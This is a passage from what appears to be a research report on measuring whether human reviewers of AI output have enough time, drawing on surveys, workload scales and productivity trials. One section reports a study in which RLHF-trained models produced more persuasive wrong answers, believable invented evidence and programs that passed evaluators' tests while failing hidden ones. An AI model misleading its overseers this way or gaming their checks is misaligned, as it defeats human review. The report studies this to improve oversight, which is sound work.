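The differences in the first three rows are too large to be due to chance, but the difference in the last row might be. The interviews suggest that some developers felt pressure because they wanted to unblock colleagues, and others because their managers counted merged changes. One said that the people submitting code "want an approval, they don't want a review".

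Of these questions, the one about thoroughness comes closest to measuring whether reviewers have enough time, but each reviewer decides what counts as thorough. Someone who wants to trace every function call will fall short more often than someone who is content to skim. Reviewers can also lower their standards over time. More than half of respondents said they now had less patience and focus for review, and one interviewee no longer had the patience to read line by line. A developer like that may stop reporting rushed reviews despite having no more time than before.

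Respondents also picked the two most helpful ways of coping with the load, leaving aside AI review tools. The most common choice, at 27 per cent, was expecting authors to review their own changes first, while 11 per cent chose assigning more people or hours to review. Fewer had seen extra people or hours tried (31 per cent, against 41 per cent for self-review), but that isn't enough to explain the gap. Like the patent examiners, many of these reviewers would benefit from work that takes less time to check. They still valued time. Among changes to their own habits, setting aside more time for review tied for first place with concentrating on selected parts of a change.

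The interviews and the survey disagreed in places. Interviewees complained that authors increasingly ignored their comments, whereas survey respondents said this happened less often than before. Newman and colleagues suggest that the interviewees' heavier review loads may explain the difference. If so, an average across all staff can look acceptable even when the few people who do most of the reviewing are overloaded, so a company should publish separate results for its busiest reviewers.

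#### Why people with AI review tools found it no easier

Newman and colleagues tested whether reviewers have less difficulty keeping up when they use AI tools, which can summarise a change, draft comments and point out risky passages. They used four measures: whether respondents had used AI for review, how often they did so, whether they had seen AI comments on changes they reviewed, and how often they saw them. None of the four was associated with less difficulty, and respondents who had used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty than those who hadn't.

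The most likely reason is that reviewers who are already overloaded turn to AI. One interviewee, for example, built a review agent after realising that reviewing could fill eight hours a day. The survey can't rule out that these reviewers would have struggled even more without AI tools.

The tools also create work. Among people who answered questions about them, 54 per cent said that at least half the time the AI comments missed important issues, and 53 per cent that the comments were too long or complex. Twenty-eight per cent said the comments were often hard or slow to verify, and 46 per cent often worried that they hadn't looked closely enough themselves after relying on AI.

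Yet 78 per cent said that AI had improved the quality of their reviews, and 68 per cent that it had made them faster. Reviewers could still be spending more time on reviews in total. If a tool cuts a review from 30 minutes to 20 but the number of changes doubles, total review time rises by a third. A company could test whether AI tools reduce the load by giving them to a randomly chosen half of its teams, though 82 per cent of the people in this survey had already used one.

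### Surveys by vendors and AI laboratories

LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers, surveyed 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, 325 of whom completed the questionnaire. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports that 45 per cent of respondents named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. Review cycles had slowed for 38 per cent since AI tools arrived and sped up for 25 per cent.

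The CodeRabbit survey agrees with the larger survey about the direction of change, but it is weaker evidence that reviewers lack time. CodeRabbit profits if companies believe human review is a bottleneck. Many questions were about the respondent's organisation, and a manager may not know how thoroughly the engineers read. A slow review cycle may also consist mostly of waiting.

The more useful LeadDev results are about how well people understand AI-written code. Although 82 per cent said developers still review most or all of it by hand, 58 per cent said they grasped its intent but not every detail, and another 11 per cent mostly checked that it ran and passed its tests. Only 22 per cent said their organisation tracked defects that escape into production, so most of these companies couldn't compare what their reviewers say with the defects they miss.

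Small differences in wording may explain some of the conflicting survey figures. In another LeadDev survey, Harness' *State of AI-Driven Software Releases* (2026), 29 per cent of 500 engineering leaders reported more time spent on code review than before. Kerner cites a survey by the outsourcing company BairesDev in which 67 per cent of developers spent more time reviewing *AI-generated* code than a year earlier. The second figure would rise even if total review time stayed the same, because AI now writes more of the code.

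No AI laboratory appears to have published a survey asking its own staff whether they have enough time to review AI outputs. The nearest examples are surveys on other subjects. Anthropic reported that its engineers and researchers used Claude in 60 per cent of their work and felt 50 per cent more productive, in a study that covered 132 engineers and 53 interviews, according to Entrepreneur's *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI*. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* describes a survey of 16 Anthropic staff members that the company used to help judge how capable a model was.

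Researchers at Google analysed 1,110 written comments from software engineers about how AI tools had affected their work, and code review was among the four main subjects (DORA's *Balancing AI tensions* describes the method). Such comments can reveal problems nobody had thought to ask about, but they don't show what share of engineers have them. If the company Newman and colleagues studied is indeed Microsoft, which also develops AI models, their survey comes closest to an AI laboratory's survey of its own reviewers. However, their survey doesn't cover the people who read flagged logs of agent activity.

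### Rating time pressure after a single review

Surveys about the past six weeks depend on memory. A reviewer can instead rate one review immediately after finishing it, commonly with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland published in 1988. It has six scales, each from 0 to 100. On the *temporal demand* scale, the reviewer rates how hurried or rushed the pace of the task was.

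The simplest score is the average of the six ratings. In the original version, people also compare the scales in 15 pairs and choose the one in each pair that contributed more to their workload. A scale's weight is the number of times they choose it. If a reviewer picks temporal demand in all five of its pairs, it gets a third of the weight in the total score.

A survey's total can hide which reviews are rushed. For example, one engineer might rush through a routine change while another has all afternoon to review a difficult piece of encryption code.

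| Scale | Rushed routine review | Unhurried difficult review |
|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 60 | 95 |
| Physical demand | 5 | 5 |
| Temporal demand | 95 | 20 |
| Performance (0 is perfect, 100 is failure) | 60 | 45 |
| Effort | 60 | 95 |
| Frustration | 50 | 70 |
| Average | 55 | 55 |

Both reviews score 55, but more time would probably help only the first engineer. The second may need training or a colleague who knows cryptography. An organisation that uses NASA-TLX to study review time should therefore report temporal demand separately.

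The scale is most useful for comparisons, since no particular score means that a reviewer had too little time. An engineer can feel hurried and still find every fault, and one who approves a change after forty seconds may feel no pressure. A trial could, for example, give doctors more time per note in some sessions. If they feel less rushed but catch no more planted errors, the extra time has made the work more pleasant but not more accurate.

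### Writing the questions

A survey question about whether reviewers have enough time should specify the task and the standard. "Do you have enough time for your work?" covers meetings and email as well as reviewing. GAO's question was better because it specified a thorough examination, although examiners may disagree about what "thorough" means. A hospital could leave much less room for interpretation by asking doctors whether they had time to compare every drug dose in an AI-drafted note with what the patient told them.

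The survey should ask about a recent, fixed period. GAO asked about a "typical" workload, so each examiner had to decide what was typical, and some may have thought of their worst month. The nurses answered about their last shift, which they could remember well. One shift may be unusually quiet, but that averages out across thousands of nurses. It won't average out in a team of twelve, so a survey that small would do better to ask about the past two weeks and to avoid the week before a big release.

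Asking which steps people skipped gives a manager something specific to fix. The nurses' questionnaire counted only tasks they had missed for lack of time. A questionnaire for AI reviewers should also let them report steps they skipped for other reasons, such as not knowing how to do them or thinking them pointless, since more time won't solve those problems.

Reviewers also have to feel safe admitting that they approved something without reading it properly. Newman and colleagues ran an anonymous survey. GAO's survey was confidential, so GAO knew who had replied, but it is independent of the patent office. *Survey of U.S. Patent Examiners* (2016) explains that GAO published only combined results and withheld nearly all the written comments in case they identified someone. Unlike an anonymous survey, a confidential one let GAO try to telephone 1,102 people who hadn't completed it. A company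 could protect reviewers' identities and still follow up with those who hadn't replied by hiring an outside firm to collect the answers. It should also avoid publishing results for very small groups. If it has only two database reviewers, for example, colleagues will know whose answers they are reading.

Finally, whoever runs the survey should report how many people didn't answer and consider what they might have said. The busiest reviewers may have no time for a questionnaire, or they may be the keenest to complain. GAO adjusted its results for differences in response between technology groups and between examiners with more and less experience. A simpler check is to work out the two most extreme possibilities. If a share *r* of the people invited reply, and a share *p* of those say they lack time, then the share of everyone invited who lacks time is

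at least *r* × *p*, and at most *r* × *p* + (1 − *r*).

For the patent examiners, with *r* at 80 per cent and *p* at 70 per cent, the range is 56 to 76 per cent, so most examiners lacked time even if every non-respondent had enough. For the code reviewers' difficulty in keeping up, with *r* at 9 per cent and *p* at 62 per cent, the range is 6 to 97 per cent. The true percentage is very unlikely to be near either end, but having 2,590 replies doesn't narrow the range. A company would learn more by surveying 200 randomly chosen reviewers, if it could persuade 160 of them to answer.

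#### A model questionnaire

The example survey below is for engineers who review code written by AI agents. Nobody has tested it, so a company should first try it on a few reviewers and ask them what they took each question to mean. GAO tested its own draft in person on three examiners, a supervisor and a quality specialist.

*Please answer about changes written by coding agents that you reviewed in the last ten working days. A thorough review is one that would probably find any security hole or wrong result, including in other code that the change affects.*

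1. How many of these changes did you review? (If none, stop here.)
2. How much paid working time did you have for reviewing them thoroughly, given your other duties? *Much more than needed / somewhat more / about as much as needed / somewhat less / much less / don't know*
3. Think of the last one you approved. For each step below, choose *done*, *not needed*, *skipped for lack of time* or *skipped for another reason*.
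   - Reading every changed line
   - Checking other code that depends on the change
   - Running the changed code
   - Checking what the tests cover
   - Getting an answer about anything unclear
4. How hurried or rushed was that review, from 0 (not at all) to 100 (extremely)?
5. How many hours did you spend reviewing these changes outside your paid hours?
6. What would most improve your reviews? *More time / smaller changes / clearer explanations / better tools / training / more freedom to reject changes / nothing*

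The third question is about the last approval because people asked to choose an example would probably pick a memorable one. The fifth has the same purpose as GAO's questions on overtime.

Suppose the company sends this to all 50 of its reviewers, 40 reply, and 24 of those choose "somewhat less" or "much less" for the second question. It should report that 60 per cent of respondents lacked time, that 80 per cent of reviewers responded, and that between 48 and 68 per cent of all 50 lacked time. If lack of time also explains most of the skipped steps, the company has a good case for adding reviewers or holding back some of the agents' changes. It should then repeat the questions in the same words to see whether the answers improve.

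## When reviewers misjudge or misreport the time they need

A sufficiency survey works only if reviewers know whether they have enough time and are willing to say so. One doctor who signs AI-drafted notes after two minutes each may believe that two minutes is enough. Another may know that it isn't and still tick "about as much as needed" because the clinic's manager will see the form. Since their answers look identical, the survey can't show which doctor needs to find out what errors they are missing and which needs a safer way to answer.

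### Why reviewers don't notice what they miss

Missing an error in a note feels the same to a doctor as reviewing a note that had none. The doctor learns of the mistake only if someone else finds it and reports back.

Suppose a doctor signs 1,000 notes, 20 of which contain a wrong dose, and one in ten missed errors leads to a complaint. If the doctor catches 16 errors and misses four, there will probably be no complaint. If the doctor speeds up and catches only 10, the other 10 will lead to about one complaint. The doctor now misses half the errors instead of a fifth, but remembers only ten catches and one complaint, which suggests a catch rate of 91 per cent. The doctor might even take the drop in errors found as a sign that the AI system has improved.

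Reviewers do find out about some of the errors they miss. An engineer who approves a change that crashes the online shop will hear about it within the hour, but a security hole in the same change could stay hidden for years. Engineers therefore probably have a better idea of how long they need to catch bugs that cause crashes than to catch security holes.

### When feelings and performance diverge

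Without feedback, reviewers have to go by how the work felt. In *Dissociation of performance and subjective measures of workload*, Wickens and Yeh (1988) set out a theory of when that feeling is a poor guide to performance. In their theory, performance depends on how much mental effort people put in, how efficient that effort is, and whether their tasks compete for the same mental resources. The feeling of workload rises mainly with total effort and with how much people have to hold in working memory.

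The theory grew out of experiments in which people followed a moving target with a hand control, sometimes while doing a memory task. *The Dissociation of Subjective Measures of Mental Workload and Performance* (Yeh and Wickens, 1984) describes earlier studies in which people did better at two easy tasks together than at one hard task, but rated the easy pair as more work. In the paper's own three experiments, people who put in more effort performed better and felt a heavier workload, but competition between tasks harmed performance more than the ratings indicated.

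If this applies to review, a doctor who reads a note while following a colleague's conversation may miss more than they would expect from how strained they feel, since both tasks use language. A doctor who concentrates hard on a difficult note may feel overloaded and still catch everything. But this evidence comes from laboratory tasks that lasted minutes, and Yeh and Wickens acknowledge that ratings and performance usually agree fairly well. They also expected the effort of responding to affect ratings less than the effort of perceiving and thinking, but it affected them just as much.

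#### Getting used to a shortage

Research on sleep suggests that people can stop noticing a persistent problem. In *The cumulative cost of additional wakefulness*, Van Dongen, Maislin and colleagues (2003) assigned 48 healthy adults to spend four, six or eight hours a night in bed for 14 days, or to go without sleep for three nights. Performance in the four-hour and six-hour groups worsened steadily, until it was as poor as that of people kept awake for up to two nights. Participants' ratings of their own sleepiness rose sharply at first but only slightly after that, and didn't clearly differ between the four-hour and six-hour groups.

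In *Neurobehavioral performance in young adults living on a 28-h day* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2009), participants' reactions slowed week by week for six weeks, but they thought they were getting faster. They did improve at a separate arithmetic test, which may have misled them.

People sometimes notice when their performance drops. Young adults in *Mild to moderate partial sleep deprivation is associated with increased impulsivity* tried harder after losing sleep but still did worse, and they knew they had. The paper suggests that this awareness may fade after repeated nights of short sleep.

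The comparison with sleep loss is only an analogy, because sleep loss impairs people's ability to judge their own performance and a short review slot doesn't do that by itself. Still, it gives a company reason to survey reviewers soon after their workload rises, while they can still compare it with their old workload. If the share who report too little time stays flat over the next year, reviewers may have got used to the shortage.

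Professional training doesn't guarantee good self-assessment either. *Accuracy of Physician Self-assessment Compared With Observed Measures of Competence* (Davis, Mazmanian and colleagues, 2006) reviewed research comparing doctors' views of their own competence with outside measurements. Davis told HealthDay, in *Doctors Often Overestimate Their Expertise*, that doctors misjudged themselves in two-thirds of the 17 studies. But none of the research described here compared people's views on whether they had enough time to review something with measurements of what they missed.

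### Developers who thought they were faster

The best-known example of people misjudging their time with AI comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers with an average of five years' experience on their software projects. The developers listed 246 real tasks, averaging about two hours each, and could use AI tools only on those the researchers picked at random.

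| Who estimated, and when | Effect of AI on the time per task |
|---|---|
| Economists, forecasting | 39% less |
| Machine learning experts, forecasting | 38% less |
| Developers, before the tasks | 24% less |
| Developers, after the study | 20% less |
| Measured | 19% more |

The measured slowdown is uncertain, with a 95 per cent interval from 2 to 39 per cent. Lijo re-analysed the data with a more cautious method for such a small group and got an interval that just includes no effect. The developers' mistake is much clearer than the slowdown, because the 20 per cent saving they believed in is far outside both intervals.

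The measured times also came from the developers, who reported the time spent on each task after finishing it. They evidently knew roughly how long each task took, but couldn't combine these times into a correct overall impression. To judge how much time AI saved, they also had to imagine how long the same work would have taken without it. A reviewer can more easily report the minutes spent on the last change than say whether reviews in general take too long.

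The trial measured how fast developers completed programming tasks and didn't test whether anyone had enough time to review. Its closest proxy for missed errors is the time developers spent fixing their work after a colleague reviewed it. Lijo calculates that this averaged 14.9 minutes for tasks with AI and 9.7 minutes for tasks without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

Developers who overestimate how much time AI saves them could still leave too little time for review. Suppose a developer expects AI to cut a ten-hour job to eight hours, but it takes 11.9. The job is then almost four hours over schedule, and review is an obvious place to save time because it comes near the end.

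#### The follow-up

The AI tools in the trial are now far out of date. In August 2025 METR began a second experiment with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. Its February update, METR (2026), estimates that AI cut the time per task by 18 per cent for the returning developers and 4 per cent for the new ones. Both confidence intervals extend to a 9 per cent slowdown.

METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks the real saving is probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30 and 50 per cent of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. Some developers also found it hard to report their time because they worked on something else while an agent ran. A reviewer who switches between the outputs of several agents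 will have the same difficulty reporting their time.

The follow-up therefore suggests that AI tools now save developers time, but it does not suggest that developers have become better at estimating how much. In a separate survey of 349 technical workers (METR, 2026), the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. METR knew of only one study, its own 2025 trial, that had compared such claims with an experiment on the same people.

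### Convincing answers and short reviews

Reviewers may also misjudge the time they need because AI output has become more convincing. AI companies often train language models with *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which rewards a model for answers that people rate highly. A second model usually supplies the ratings in people's place. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether RLHF also makes wrong answers harder to spot in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*.

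Evaluators checked either a model's answer to a question about a long passage, along with the model's argument for it, or a program the model had written. They had three minutes for each question and ten for each program, and could run the programs. The table shows how often they accepted wrong answers before and after the models' RLHF training, counting only items that both versions of the model got wrong.

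| What evaluators checked | What the training rewarded | Wrong answers accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Answers about a passage | Arguments that a model of human judges found convincing | 41% → 65% |
| Answers about a passage | Answers that a model of chatbot users' preferences scored highly | 47% → 70% |
| Programs | Passing the two easiest tests | 30% → 48% |

The evaluators put in at least as much effort. They used the full three minutes for questions either way. For programs, their average time rose slightly, from 540 to 558 seconds, and they wrote a few more tests. A manager could not have spotted the problem from time records.

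If the search formula applied here, the time needed to catch 95 per cent of the faulty programs would have risen from about 22 minutes to 38. This is a rough extrapolation, because an evaluator who is convinced that a program works may not change their mind if given more time.

The trained models' arguments were more consistent, and their invented evidence was more believable. Their faulty programs were harder to read, but these programs had fewer of the obvious errors evaluators looked for first and often passed every test an evaluator wrote. In one example, the trained model's program passed the evaluator's tests and the untrained model's program failed them, even though the trained model's program passed only 27 per cent of the full set of tests and the untrained model's passed 58 per cent.

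The three-minute limit for each question was very tight. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or very roughly 3,750 words, which would take an average reader almost 16 minutes. Reading one in three minutes would take 1,250 words a minute, too fast to read with understanding. Wen and colleagues didn't test a longer limit, so the experiment can't show whether enough time would have protected the evaluators.

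#### Faults in the training

Later work casts doubt on the claim that ordinary RLHF caused these results. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that it cut the passages so short that in 86 to 88 per cent of cases the model didn't have enough information to answer. The model that scored the answers was not given the passage, so it could reward a persuasive argument but could not check whether it was true.

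Chandna and colleagues repeated the version of the training that used chatbot users' preferences, this time with full passages and a newer model. The share of correct answers rose from 49 to 72 per cent, and they found no sign that the model was learning to score well without being right. They didn't repeat the other two versions or the tests with human evaluators. They accept that training on human approval can reward misleading people, but think these faults greatly exaggerated the effect.

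The criticism concerns how the models became misleading, so the results from human reviewers are still good evidence that people can spend as long as before on more persuasive answers and yet accept many more wrong ones. They provide little evidence of how often today's models produce such answers.

#### Clean drafts

AI output can make a short review feel complete even without such training. People often use visible mistakes, such as misspellings, to decide how closely to check the rest. This makes some sense with human authors, because someone who is careless with spelling is probably careless with numbers too.

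Suppose one draft in five has a wrong figure, whether a person or an AI system wrote it. Among drafts by people, suppose visible slips appear in 60 per cent of those with a wrong figure and 20 per cent of those without. A person's draft with no visible slips then has about an 11 per cent chance of containing a wrong figure. If the AI system almost never makes visible slips, the chance for its clean drafts stays at about 20 per cent. Reviewers who learned from colleagues' drafts to relax after a tidy first page can't rely on that habit when reviewing the AI system's drafts.

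A good record can have a similar effect. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports an experiment in which AI advisers became more persuasive if they had been helpful earlier, even though they were wrong half the time in the final round. Human advisers gained no such advantage. Reviewers who reasonably trust a system with a good record may not notice when that record no longer predicts its accuracy.

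### Reviewers who know and don't say so

Financial auditors have had this problem for decades. An audit firm sets a time budget for each part of an audit, and staff who exceed it risk a poor evaluation. An auditor who can't finish a check in that time can ask for more, finish it unpaid and leave the hours off the timesheet, or sign it off as done without finishing it. In the 1990s David Otley and Bernard Pierce surveyed senior audit staff at large firms in Ireland, and found that unrecorded hours and false sign-offs were both more common when budgets were hard to meet. Since respondents were admitting misconduct, the true rates were probably higher, but some of those who admitted it may have blamed the budget as an excuse.

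Under-recorded hours and early sign-offs both make a tight budget look adequate, and the firm may then use those records to set next year's budget. The same could happen with AI review. Suppose a software company's engineers need 25 minutes to review each of 300 changes a week, but their target is 20. If they take the full 25 minutes and record 20, the records will omit 25 hours of work a week. If each reviewer has eight hours a week for reviews, a company that uses these records to set its case weights will have about three reviewers too few.

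**Planted errors won't reveal unrecorded work**, since engineers who finish their reviews at home may catch them all. To find that work, the company would have to compare the timesheets with the review software's log, which might show approvals at eleven at night. Planted errors are better at revealing early sign-offs, because an engineer who skipped the check will usually miss the error.

#### Quotas

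A quota makes it harder for reviewers to admit they are short of time, because asking for more looks like admitting they are slow. The only reviewer to complain looks like the problem, even if everyone else is struggling too. The patent examiner who called asking for more time a cardinal sin was working under output targets.

Quotas may also make people feel busier. In the experiment in *Dissociations among measures of mental workload*, people rated their workload higher when feedback showed they were further from a goal, but the feedback didn't affect the other measures, such as reaction time. A screen that shows reviewers how many items they have left could have the same effect. A quota can therefore make reviewers feel busier even as they report a smaller shortage of time to their manager.

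#### Named surveys

Reviewers may also be less candid when a survey identifies them. Chan and colleagues raise a related concern that, in surveys on high-stakes decisions at AI companies, researchers may protect their reputation by understating how much AI contributed.

A company can measure how much its reviewers underreport time shortages by giving a random half of them a named form and the other half an anonymous one. If 25 per cent report a shortage on the named form and 45 per cent on the anonymous one, and the groups are large enough to rule out chance, fear of being identified probably explains most of the difference.

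*Randomised response* protects people even if someone sees their answers. Each reviewer privately flips a coin before answering a question such as "Have you approved a change in the past two weeks without finishing the checks it needed?" Those who get heads say yes whatever the truth, and those who get tails answer honestly, so nobody can tell whether a particular yes came from the coin. If 70 per cent say yes, the coin accounts for about 50 points. The other 20 points come from the half who answered honestly, so about 40 per cent of reviewers have approved a change too early.

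This protection makes the result less precise. With 100 reviewers, the margin of error is about 18 percentage points, compared with 10 for a direct question that everyone answers honestly. The method is therefore unsuitable for a team of twelve.

### Staff who overstate a shortage

Reviewers may also overstate how much time they need. If a company promises to hire more people wherever the survey shows a shortage, every team has a reason to report one. Reviewers may also exaggerate without meaning to, because they remember their worst week best or assume that work that felt exhausting needed more time.

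One way to test a claim of need is to ask what people would give up. The median respondent to METR's survey said they would give up 29 per cent of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. METR considered this weak evidence, partly because nobody had to pay, and proposed taking the tools away from some respondents. A company could give reviewers a real choice between an extra hour a week for review and an extra hour for their own projects. But this would measure what reviewers prefer rather than what they need, since even a conscientious engineer might choose the project.

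It is better to give engineers the extra minutes they ask for in randomly chosen weeks, and see whether they catch more planted errors.

### Does "not enough time" deserve more weight?

Believing reviewers who say they lack time and doubting those who say they have enough makes sense only if reviewers keep quiet about a real shortage more often than they report one that doesn't exist.

Let *a* be the share of reviewers short of time who say so, and *b* the share of reviewers with enough time who nevertheless say they are short. Hearing "not enough" multiplies the odds that the reviewer is short of time by *a*/*b*. Hearing "enough" multiplies the odds that the reviewer has enough by (1 − *b*)/(1 − *a*). As long as *a* is larger than *b*, "not enough" is the stronger evidence whenever

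*a* + *b* < 1,

which is the same as saying that more reviewers hide or overlook a real shortage (1 − *a*) than report a false one (*b*).

The percentages below are invented to show how much this can matter. The last two columns assume that half of all reviewers are short of time.

| Survey | Short of time and say so (*a*) | Have enough but say they are short (*b*) | Chance that "not enough" is true | Chance that "enough" is true |
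|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous, with no staffing decision at stake | 50% | 10% | 83% | 64% |
| Named, in a team with a quota | 20% | 2% | 91% | 55% |
| Used to decide which teams can hire | 90% | 60% | 60% | 80% |

"Enough time" is almost useless as evidence in the named survey, because nearly everyone says it. It is the stronger answer in the hiring survey, where reviewers who give it are arguing against their own interest.

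In most surveys of AI reviewers, "not enough time" probably deserves more weight than "enough". People stay silent about a shortage because they fear the consequences or because they don't know what they have missed, and the second reason applies even on an anonymous form. Reports of a shortage have also agreed fairly well with other evidence where researchers could compare the two. Patent examiners' complaints fit what happened to their decisions when their hours fell, and nurses' reports of missed care were associated with patient deaths.

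Surveying more reviewers doesn't solve the problem if they all misjudge the time they need for the same reason. Forty engineers who have never learned which security holes they missed may all say they have enough time, but their answers together are little more evidence than one engineer's.

| Answer | When it deserves weight | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| "Not enough time" | The reviewer can name the steps they skipped, and the answer won't win the team more staff | Give more time in randomly chosen sessions and see whether the catch rate rises |
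| "Enough time" | The reviewer knows their recent catch rate, answers anonymously and does no unpaid review work | Plant errors at the current pace, and compare timesheets with the software's log |

Reviewers' answers about whether they have enough time sometimes conflict with their measured performance. If doctors say they have enough time but catch only 70 per cent of wrong doses when the hospital requires 95, the hospital shouldn't accept their answer, but it still has to find out whether they lack time or something else. If they say they don't have enough time but catch 96 per cent within their paid hours, their reviews are competent for now. The hospital should still take the complaint seriously, because the doctors may be relying on a level of effort they can't keep up. It could repeat the test in a few months to see whether they catch fewer errors.

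Telling reviewers how many planted errors they caught would give them a better basis for saying how much time they need. METR's own staff reported smaller gains from AI than any other group in its survey. METR leans towards thinking that its staff knew about the 2025 trial and adjusted their estimates towards the truth, but acknowledges that they may have overcorrected or that their work may be different. A doctor who learns that they missed six of the last twenty planted dose errors when spending two minutes on each note could also overreact, but they would have more than their own impression to judge whether two minutes is enough.
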